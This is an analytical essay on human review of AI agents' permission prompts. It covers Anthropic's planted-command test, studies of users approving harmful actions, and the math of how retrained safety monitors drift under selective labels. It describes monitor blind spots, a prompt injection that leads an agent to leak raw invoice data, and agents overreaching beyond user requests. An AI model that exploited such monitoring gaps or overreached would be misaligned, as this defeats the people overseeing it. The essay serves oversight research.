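None of these experiments involved AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the same problems apply to agents, because users have to supervise an agent while pursuing their own goals, and the agent produces information faster than they can review it. They add that as a system takes over more of the work, its supervisor gradually gets less practice at the skills needed when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

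### Anthropic's test with planted commands

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch a dangerous permission prompt. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

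The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using these decisions as training labels would have marked 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands as safe. The testers' refusals would also have added little to what the classifier already caught. Testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier rejected would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

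With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. It is less clear how well the result applies elsewhere. Anthropic built the classifier, commissioned the comparison and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. It did not list the dangerous commands in its announcement or explain who chose them. If they closely resembled the actions the classifier was designed to block, the comparison would favor the classifier.

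The announcement also gives no false denial rate for this experiment. A classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, but Anthropic's launch tests, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, suggest that it did not reach 89% that way. Without a false denial rate for the testers, we can't tell whether they recognized the danger in all 143 cases they refused or would have refused some of them whatever the command was.

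The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects, so some may have approved commands without reading them closely. A developer with a live database might be more careful. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, and clearly dangerous commands should be easier to spot than subtle ones. It is also unclear how closely the testers resembled Claude Code's users. Anthropic calls them "paid developers" in its chart of the results and "professional testers" in the text of the announcement.

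Anthropic reports that testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The drop may be due to fatigue, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

For example, suppose careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands and hasty testers refuse 4%, however long they have been working. If careful testers make up 80% of the people tested early but only 10% of those tested late, the catch rate falls from 16.8% to 5.6%. Those rates are close to Anthropic's, even though no tester in the example got tired. The two groups would have to differ this sharply to explain the whole drop, so fatigue probably accounts for some of it. The announcement does not explain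 how the vendor decided when to plant each command. Planting one early and one late in the same person's session would be a better test of fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* also examines reviewers whose attention declines with each escalation, but its results come from a model, not from observing people.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

The planted commands show how many dangerous actions people stopped. An approval rate does not, because it depends on how many of the actions were harmful in the first place. Let *h* be the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false denial rate. Then:

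Approval rate = 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*f*

If 0.5% of actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer denies only the harmful ones and approves 99.5%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%, so the two approval rates differ by only half a percentage point.

At that rate of harm, Claude Code users, with their 97% approval rate, would be rejecting six times as many prompts as a perfect reviewer. The same 97% is compatible with any catch rate:

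| Catch rate | False denial rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 97% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 97% |
| 13.6% | 2.9% | 97% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 97% |

Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier figure for Claude Code was 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands worth rejecting.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, a comparison Anthropic uses to support its concern about reflexive clicking. This is good evidence that users do not simply accept everything the agent shows them. It also fits the finding in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that developers start overseeing coding agents during configuration and planning. A user who gives a prompt little attention may already have thought carefully about the plan.

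The comparison does not show that users neglect permission prompts, because rejecting a harmless plan is a normal way to ask for a different approach. If 40% of plans needed changes and 0.5% of commands were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would reject them at those rates. To compare users' attention to plans and commands, a researcher would need to know how many of each deserved rejection. Because users also reject harmless plans, a rejected plan is a poor training example of harm.

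The 97% also leaves out commands that users have set to run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run this way, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on an Anthropic study, reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval and that experienced users granted more autonomy.

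These settings affect the approval rate in two ways. A user who switches off prompts accepts every later command in advance, and the 97% doesn't include those commands. But a user who exempts only routine commands removes many easy approvals from the count, so the commands that still need approval are likely to deserve rejection more often.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and concludes that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a good decision, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A catch rate can't be calculated from these reports because they leave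 out cases where a user stopped the agent in time.

### When the prompt leaves out the danger

A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the approval request does not show why it is harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this problem in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

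The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The simplest showed a short description of the proposed action. Another added the exact details of the command, such as the file and recipient. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. The last showed the same facts as the third, but with an explanation of how they fitted together, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice data. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

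| What the volunteer saw | Catch rate | False denial rate | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts with the consequence explained | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Explaining the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the full log (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). Volunteers with more information also rejected more safe requests, so they may have become more suspicious. Greater suspicion cannot be the whole explanation, because overall accuracy rose from 68.3% with the simplest interface to 80.8% with the last.

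Volunteers with the simplest interface approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Fatigue probably wasn't the reason, since they made only 12 decisions in a session of about 20 minutes. They lacked facts they needed. Approving an unsafe action after reading everything on the screen is different from rubber-stamping, but it puts the same wrong label in the log.

Even with more information, volunteers approved some violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 when shown the full log and 7 of 30 when shown the explained consequence. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may not convey a connection that runs through several files.

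### Letting users write the rules

People might make better decisions if they set their own limits before the agent starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan calls this overreach.

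One group approved or denied all 18 actions. A second group approved or denied ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| How people gave permission | Participants | Overreach that went ahead | Overreach approved when a prompt appeared |
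|---|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 34 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Decided actions chosen by a model | 44 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 60.4% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, Yan estimated that participants with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those asked to decide on every action. The estimated gap with the model-filtered group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, which could have biased the comparison, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

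The main weakness was that most rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that these rules sent to them. The 16 "never" rules automatically blocked 31 cases of overreach, but also 11 actions that the task required. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any necessary action, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

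Selection probably explains part of the high approval rate for these prompts. Participants who chose "never" for private information did not receive prompts about it, so those who did may have been more permissive. Participants also changed their minds. Yan found 56 cases where a participant received a prompt about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

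Approving overreach is sometimes reasonable. In every group, at least 84% of the people who saw the prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call the user had not requested but might welcome. Reading private messages is harder to justify, yet 35% of the participants who decided every action approved it. They spent about eight seconds on each action. The study used imaginary money and messages, so people may have been less careful than they would be with their own.

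Fewer prompts did not make people noticeably stricter either. The model-filtered group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and a larger share of them involved overreach, but they still approved 46.1% of the overreach. The session was too short to show whether fewer prompts would help over a full working day.

In both experiments, people stopped far more bad actions than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. One reason may be that bad actions were rarer in Anthropic's test, where testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach. Anthropic's testers also had coding work to do, while participants in the other two studies only had to supervise. The prevalence effect and complacency would both predict a lower catch rate in Anthropic's test, although the commands and participants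 differed too. Developers should therefore be wary of applying a catch rate from a test with many harmful actions to a live system where harm is rare.

### Confidence, speed and careful review

Reviewers can be wrong without realizing it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

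Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The passing check may have reassured them, just as the silent aid reassured students in the flight simulator. Finding a defect in finished code is a different task from judging a permission prompt, so the 39% doesn't measure how often reviewers would catch dangerous actions. But the result gives reason to doubt that reviewers' confidence ratings would identify the bad labels in an oversight log.

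Participants who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience of using AI agents and fixing the defects.

Evidence is mixed on whether slower reviewers judge more accurately. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but the longer time includes making the fix. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers averaged 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly. Workers who spent longer on the task as a whole caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Labels from slow reviews can therefore still be wrong, though a very fast approval may be a sign of rubber-stamping.

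Better displays can speed up review without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the last study, they tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy, and participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The samples were too small to measure these effects precisely.

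Seeing an agent fail may make people more careful for a while. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The 11 tasks came from six people, and the overall success rate was about the same before and after a visible failure. Beck and colleagues found no lasting effect from starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three correct ones.

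Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may overestimate how careful they are, so these figures are weaker evidence than a test with planted commands.

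The survey suggests that people save their attention for requests that seem risky. About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which summarizes interviews with 17 developers, also describes spot-checking rather than full review. Checking selectively can be a sensible use of limited time, but it works only if dangerous actions look dangerous. Most testers in Anthropic's test approved dangerous actions even though they looked dangerous.

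People supervising an agent can also be very cautious. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs, known as dark patterns. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising the agent. They often avoided them by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions. But supervision was demanding. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Stopping at every surprise can also halt harmless work, and each such stop would become a false "unsafe" label in an oversight log.

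## What the next monitor learns from the log

Suppose a developer trains the next monitor on the 2,000 reviewed actions from the earlier example, using the reviewer's verdict on each action as its label. The monitor will learn to predict which actions reviewers deny. How well those predictions identify harmful actions depends on the reviewers' catch rate and false denial rate, and especially on whether those rates are the same for every kind of action.

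### From harm to denials

Take a group of escalated actions that look alike to the monitor. Let *p* be the share of them that are harmful, *r* the reviewers' catch rate and *f* their false denial rate. The denial rate in the log, *q*, is one minus the approval rate calculated earlier:

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*p*

A model trained to estimate probabilities fits these labels best when it outputs *q*. If reviewers deny 33 of 1,000 similar commands, the best output is 3.3%, even if 100 of the 1,000 were harmful. More reviews would make the estimate of *q* more precise but would not bring it closer to *p*.

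With a false denial rate of 2%, the formula gives these denial rates:

| Share of actions that are harmful | Denial rate if reviewers catch 15% | Denial rate if reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 41.0% |
| 100% | 15.0% | 80.0% |

At a catch rate of 15%, the predicted chance of denial never exceeds 15%, even for an action that is certain to do harm. A monitor that blocks actions when this chance passes 50% will therefore allow everything. A language model that learns to write "approve" or "deny" and always picks the more likely word will do the same. Either one would still agree with the reviewers on 97.6% of the actions in the example, because the reviewers approved that share.

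Ranking actions by their chance of denial still ranks them by their chance of harm, as long as *r* is greater than *f* and both are the same for every action. The developer can therefore ignore the 50% mark and escalate, say, the 5% of actions with the highest scores.

Another common remedy is to give the rare label more weight in training. If the 48 denials together count as much as the 1,952 approvals, the monitor's output passes 50% whenever an action's denial rate is above the log's average. By the formula, those are the actions whose chance of harm is above the 3% average for escalated actions. This makes the 50% threshold useful but doesn't change how the monitor ranks actions.

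Careless reviewers also make the ranking harder to learn. Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a group that is 1% harmful from one that is 10% harmful. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful cases, they deny 2.8% of the first group and 9.8% of the second, and about 180 reviews of each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they catch only 15%, they deny 2.1% and 3.3%, and the same test needs about 3,000 reviews of each group.

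### When reviewers recognize some dangers better than others

The ranking can fail if the catch rate differs between types of action. Suppose 2% of an agent's file deletions are harmful and reviewers catch half of the harmful ones, because a deletion command looks dangerous. Suppose also that 10% of the scripts the agent runs are harmful and reviewers catch only 5% of those, because the prompt shows the script's name and not its contents. With a false denial rate of 2% for both:

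- The denial rate for deletions is 2% + 48% × 2% = 2.96%.
- The denial rate for scripts is 2% + 3% × 10% = 2.3%.

The scripts are five times as likely to be harmful as the deletions, yet a monitor that predicted denials perfectly would rate the deletions as riskier. When reviewers deny harmless actions at the same rate *f* for every type, such a monitor ranks types by *p*(*r* − *f*), the chance of harm multiplied by the difference between the denial rates for harmful and harmless actions. In this example, the scripts would rank above the deletions only if reviewers denied more than 11.6% of the harmful scripts.

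Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, and neither does giving the denials more weight. A threshold low enough to catch the scripts would also catch the safer deletions. If the developer can escalate only one of the two types, the monitor will escalate the wrong one.

Experiments suggest that differences of this size are realistic. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, people caught most mistyped figures but fewer than a third of the errors they could spot only by knowing the reporting rules. Anthropic's testers were also less likely to refuse the dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier missed, although there were only 116 of those. If that pattern held generally, reviewers' verdicts would be least informative about the dangers the old monitor misses, which are the ones a developer most wants the new monitor to catch.

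False denials can distort the ranking too. If reviewers deny 6% of harmless commands that use an unfamiliar tool because they don't recognize it, a monitor would score these commands at 6% or more. A familiar type of command that is harmful 10% of the time would score only 3.3% if reviewers denied 15% of the harmful commands and 2% of the harmless ones. False denials make up a larger share of all denials when harm is rarer. If 0.5% of actions are harmful and reviewers deny them at the same 15% and 2% rates, the log contains about 27 denials of harmless actions for each denial of a harmful one, so most of what a model can learn from the denials is about reviewers' reasons other than harm.

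### The case for imitating people

A model trained on flawed human decisions can still outperform the people who made them. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model, which they called the predicted judge, to predict whether a New York bail judge would jail a defendant with a given record, and it outperformed the judges. Its training used no information about what defendants did after release, so anything it learned about risk came from the judges' choices.

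To compare the predicted judge with real judges, the researchers started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges. They then simulated jailing more of these defendants, beginning with those the model predicted judges were most likely to jail. The second most lenient fifth of judges had jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. The predicted judge achieved the same reduction by jailing only 4.7 points more. Jailing 6.6 points more reduced missed court dates by 13.4%.

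A model trained to predict judges' decisions can outperform the judges, even though they know everything in the record and also see the defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute this to the judges' inconsistency. Factors outside the record, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, sway individual decisions and on average make them worse. The model cannot reproduce these influences, so it applies the judges' general policy consistently. Psychologists have known about this effect since at least 1971, when Dawes called it "judgmental bootstrapping".

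The researchers also trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, to check whether the result came from combining many people's opinions, which can improve on a single opinion. Each of these models also did better than the actual judges. A company could in principle do the same for a single experienced reviewer, though few reviewers of agent actions will have made thousands of careful decisions.

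The same effect could help when reviewers are inattentive. If reviewers deny 60 of 100 nearly identical harmful commands and approve the rest because they are distracted, a monitor trained on these verdicts will predict a 60% chance of denial for each command. With a threshold of 50%, it blocks all 100 and so outperforms the reviewers. If the reviewers had denied only 15, the same threshold would block none, but a threshold of 10% would again block all 100. When lapses of attention are random, a monitor can learn from a small minority of correct denials, provided that harmful actions look different from harmless ones and the developer sets the threshold low enough.

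Errors that reviewers share do not average out in this way, however many reviewers there are. If reviewers cannot tell from the prompt that a file contains private data, they all approve the transfer, and the monitor learns to approve it too. In the extreme case, reviewers deny harmful and harmless actions of some type equally often. Then *r* = *f*, the formula reduces to *q* = *f*, and the verdicts contain no information about what fraction of those actions are harmful.

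The bail study shows both kinds of error. Jailing defendants in order of their predicted chance of being jailed by a judge achieved roughly half the improvement that Kleinberg and colleagues got from predicting missed court dates directly. Both models used the same records, so most of the remaining half probably reflects mistakes that judges in general make in weighing those records. The study also found that the predicted chance of jail varied widely among the riskiest fifth of defendants. Judges treated some high-risk defendants as low-risk, and did so predictably enough that a model trained to imitate them learns the same mistake.

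There are two more reasons to be cautious about applying the result to agents. Judges jailed about a quarter of defendants, so the model had many examples of both decisions, whereas reviewers in the 2,000-action example deny only 2.4% of actions. The researchers also needed court records of who failed to appear to show that imitation helped. A developer with only an oversight log could not tell whether a model that imitates the reviewers was better or worse than they were.

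### One round of retraining

Label errors have a further effect when the new monitor selects which actions reviewers see next. Suppose the 2,000 escalated actions fall into types A, B and C, with 10, 20 and 30 harmful actions respectively. To save reviewers' time, the developer programs the new monitor to automatically allow any type of action that reviewers denied less than 3% of the time. The false denial rate is still 2%.

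| Type | Actions | Harmful | Denials at a 15% catch rate | Denials at an 80% catch rate | Catch rate needed to stay under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) | 21 (2.1%) | 28 (2.8%) | Impossible |
| B | 700 | 20 (2.9%) | 17 (2.4%) | 30 (4.2%) | 37% |
| C | 300 | 30 (10.0%) | 10 (3.3%) | 29 (9.8%) | 12% |

If reviewers catch 15% of harmful actions, A and B are both dropped from review, and together they contain 30 of the 60 harmful actions that the old monitor had escalated. If reviewers catch 80%, only A is dropped, and it contains 10. The actions and the rule are the same in both cases. B is dropped in the first case because reviewers approved too many of its harmful actions and the developer took those approvals as evidence of safety.

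The last column gives the catch rate at which the formula produces a 3% denial rate. Type A leaves review however good the reviewers are, since even a perfect catch rate would produce denials for only 2.98% of its actions. A developer may reasonably accept that, because reviewing 1,000 actions to find 10 harmful ones takes a lot of reviewer time, and the rule is meant to make this kind of trade-off. Type B, however, leaves review because poor reviewing pushes its denial rate below 3%, and the developer doesn't notice that this is the reason.

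At a 15% catch rate, reviewers were stopping only 4 or 5 of the 30 harmful actions in A and B, so the immediate effect of no longer reviewing A and B is that 4 or 5 more harmful actions run. The reviewers' workload falls from 2,000 actions to 300. If the lighter load, and the higher share of harmful actions in it, raised their catch rate on C from 15% to 30%, they would stop nine harmful actions, as many as before. There is not much evidence that it would. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts were no stricter.

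The greater loss is information. Suppose that a month later the company upgrades the agent, and the new version handles B's commands badly, so that 200 of every 700 are harmful instead of 20. The monitor allows all 700 either way, and the log shows 700 allowed actions with no verdicts. No analysis of later logs can distinguish the two situations, because nothing in the logs depends on how many of the actions were harmful. A developer could find out in other ways, for example from a user who complains that files disappeared, or by having people label a random sample of the allowed actions.

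If the developer labels allowed actions safe, the new data will seem to support the decision. In the first round, reviewers denied 17 of 700 B actions, or 2.4%. Adding 700 automatic approvals from the second round lowers the rate to 1.2%, and another 700 from the third lowers it to 0.8%. The monitor's confidence that B actions are safe increases each round, although no human has reviewed another example.

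Chance adds to the problem because a type that leaves review never returns, while one that stays is tested again each round. Type C should have about ten denials in 300 actions, and it leaves if it has eight or fewer. Random variation in denials will produce that result about one time in three, even if nothing about C changes. With a fresh batch of 300 actions each round, C has about a one-in-five chance of still being under review after four rounds. By then the monitor could be allowing every type, including the one that is 10% harmful.

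A real monitor scores actions individually rather than by type, so an action could drift back above the threshold when the model changes. The mechanism needs only a group of actions that consistently scores too low for review. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, propose a related loop for uses including agents' tool calls. A lightweight model predicts how useful each call would be, a system that uses more computation carries out the calls that score above a threshold, and the results update the lightweight model. The researchers aim to save computation and acknowledge that exploration reduces the saving. A tool call below the threshold produces no result, so the lightweight model has no outcome from which to learn that it was wrong to reject the call.

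### How far retraining can go wrong

Agents react to monitors, although the retraining example assumed that the agent proposes the same actions whatever the monitor does. When auto mode blocks a command, Claude Code looks for another route, so a stricter monitor changes the actions that later monitors have to judge. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that affect the population they make predictions about. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020 and analyzed repeated retraining, in which the developer deploys a model, collects data from the population after it has responded, and fits the next model to those data. They showed that under certain conditions, including a weak enough reaction from the population, the sequence approaches a *stable* model, one that is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

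That result assumes that every case receives a label. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied what happens when only cases that score above a threshold are labeled. Their main application is lending, but the analysis also applies to reviewers' verdicts when a monitor escalates actions above a fixed score.

Their central example has two kinds of case, which in monitoring terms could be file edits and shell commands. File edits make up 90% of actions and shell commands 10%, and in this artificial world every action is harmful. The monitor has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum *B*. It scores shell commands at θ and file edits at −θ, converts the score into a probability of harm with the standard logistic function, and escalates actions that score at least zero.

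If the developer has labels for everything, θ = 0 gives the best predictions on average. This single number moves the predictions for shell commands and file edits in opposite directions. Raising it improves the prediction for shell commands but worsens it for file edits, which are nine times as common. At θ = 0, the monitor predicts a 50% chance of harm for both.

If the current monitor has any θ above zero, file edits score below zero, so reviewers see only shell commands, all of which are harmful. A larger θ always fits these labels better, because it raises the predicted chance of harm for shell commands and there are no labeled file edits that could worsen the fit. Retraining therefore moves θ all the way to *B*. If *B* is 5, the new monitor gives shell commands a 99.3% chance of harm and file edits a 0.7% chance. Every later round produces the same labels and the same θ.

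The right answer is 0 and retraining reaches *B*, so the error spans the whole range the developer allowed. Valdrighi and colleagues use this example to prove that retraining on observed labels can end as far from the right model as the parameter range permits. Missing labels alone cause the failure, because each observed label is correct and the actions do not react to the monitor.

The proof shows how bad the worst case can be, but not how bad a typical case is. The example depends on a very restricted monitor. With a second adjustable number that could raise the scores of both kinds together, the monitor could correctly score everything as harmful. Real monitors are far more flexible, but they too have to extrapolate to actions nobody reviewed.

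### A worst-case method and its guarantee

Valdrighi and colleagues propose limiting the damage by keeping the unlabeled cases in the training data and assigning each a range instead of a label. For a monitor, the developer might specify that the chance of denial for some unreviewed action is between *l* and *u*. The expected penalty for a given prediction changes linearly with the true chance, so the largest penalty is always at one end of the range. The method trains on a smooth upper bound of that largest penalty for unlabeled cases, and on the ordinary penalty for labeled ones.

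The guarantee concerns how far the resulting model can be from the one the developer would have obtained with every label. For logistic regression, the gap after one round of training is at most:

(*R* / γ) × average of (1 − *O*)(*u* − *l*)

Here *O* is 1 for a labeled case and 0 for an unlabeled one, *R* is a limit on the size of the inputs, and γ measures how sharply the training penalty curves around its minimum. The bound shrinks as more cases are labeled or the ranges narrow. In a log where 98% of actions are unreviewed and the developer knows nothing about them, every range is 0 to 1 and the average is 0.98, which may make the bound too large to be useful. If the ranges are ten percentage points wide, the average falls to 0.098.

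Over many rounds, the gaps accumulate only up to a limit. Suppose retraining with all labels would at least halve the distance to the stable model each round. If the worst-case method adds a gap of at most κ per round, its distance from the stable model eventually stays within about 2κ. More generally, if retraining with all labels multiplies the distance by at most η, where η < 1, the limit is κ / (1 − η). The method may not settle on one model, as the researchers prove only that it eventually stays within about this distance.

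Valdrighi and colleagues get useful ranges by assuming that similar cases have similar chances of a positive label. A constant, *L*, limits how much the chance can change per unit of distance between cases. If reviewers deny 10% of some kind of action, *L* is 0.15, and an unreviewed action is 0.4 units away, then its chance of denial is between 4% and 16%. Labels from earlier monitors count too, so the ranges can only narrow as the reviewed region grows, as long as the chances themselves do not change.

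Each of these assumptions is weaker for agents. A command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by a single character from one that deletes the whole disk, so a small distance may not mean a similar risk. Upgrading the agent can change how often a type of action is harmful, which makes ranges based on old labels unreliable. Even if the ranges are right, they limit only the chance that a reviewer would deny the action, so a developer who wants to limit the chance of harm would first have to deal with the reviewers' errors.

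*L* is also hard to determine in lending. Valdrighi and colleagues note that when a fixed threshold decides who gets a loan, *L* cannot be determined from accepted applicants alone. In their main experiments they assume that the lender knows *L*, and in an additional one they estimate it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. The guarantee therefore depends on either an assumption that cannot be tested with the log or labels for some randomly chosen cases.

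The researchers tested the method in a simulated lending market based on American credit scores. In each of 400 rounds, a lender received 100,000 applications and retrained its model, and its decisions changed applicants' later scores. The worst-case method came closer to the stable model than the alternatives did. Retraining only on accepted applicants ended farther away, and a method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost no better. A statistical correction called a doubly robust estimator diverged, possibly because it needs every applicant to have some chance of acceptance.

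In this simulation, the lender's average loss was 0.336 whether *L* was correct or off by 50% in either direction. Setting *L* too low brought the model closer to the stable one, but the ranges may then exclude the true values, and the guarantee no longer holds. Credit risk changes smoothly with credit score, so the simulation was a favorable test of the smoothness assumption.

### What researchers have found over repeated rounds

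A developer who retrains on selected labels may think the monitor is improving while it gets worse. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) reports this pattern in credit scoring. The researchers examined several forms of reject inference as a lender repeatedly retrained its model. Accuracy rose, but recall, the share of the cases of interest that a model finds, collapsed. In practice, they report, the model increasingly failed to screen out people who default. They found the pattern with two machine learning methods on three real lending datasets.

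A monitor's accuracy can rise while its recall falls. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of the 2,000 escalated actions, including 40 of the 60 harmful ones. It makes 80 mistakes (20 misses and 60 false alarms), so its accuracy is 96%. A later monitor flags only 20 actions, 15 of them harmful. It makes 50 mistakes (45 misses and 5 false alarms), so accuracy rises to 97.5%, but recall falls from 67% to 25%. A monitor that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 97%, higher than the first monitor's.

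These figures assume that the developer knows which actions are harmful. Selective labels can hide even more of the monitor's errors. In the A, B and C example, once A and B are no longer reviewed, a developer who labels their 1,700 actions safe will count the monitor as right about all of them, including the 30 harmful ones. If the monitor flagged every harmful action in C, its recall would appear to be 100%, although it had found only 30 of the 60 harmful actions.

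Scarone and Baeza-Yates also tested a lender that deliberately approves some applicants it would normally reject. The lender is most accurate when it approves none of them, since many default, but the information it gains from approving some helps it screen out defaulters. A developer who chooses between monitors on accuracy alone may therefore reject the procedure that would reveal the problem.

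Keeping old data in the training set does not necessarily stop the drift. Chen, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring*, studied cloud computing, where an operator predicts demand and provides that much capacity. When demand exceeds capacity, the operator doesn't learn by how much, so it fully observes only the cases with low demand. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner that averages these cases with older, complete data will aim too low even if it starts at the correct average.

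Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, so the average is 50. An operator who provides 50 units fully observes only demand below 50, which averages 25. If old and new data count equally, the next target is halfway between 50 and 25, or 37.5. The following target is about 34, and later ones settle near 33. If the operator had used only the new data, the target would have halved every round and approached zero. Old data limit the error in this example, but the target still settles a third below the true average. Chen and colleagues confirmed the downward pull in simulations. An oversight log differs because reviewers can reach wrong verdicts, but a developer who mixes an old log with new selected labels could face a similar pull.

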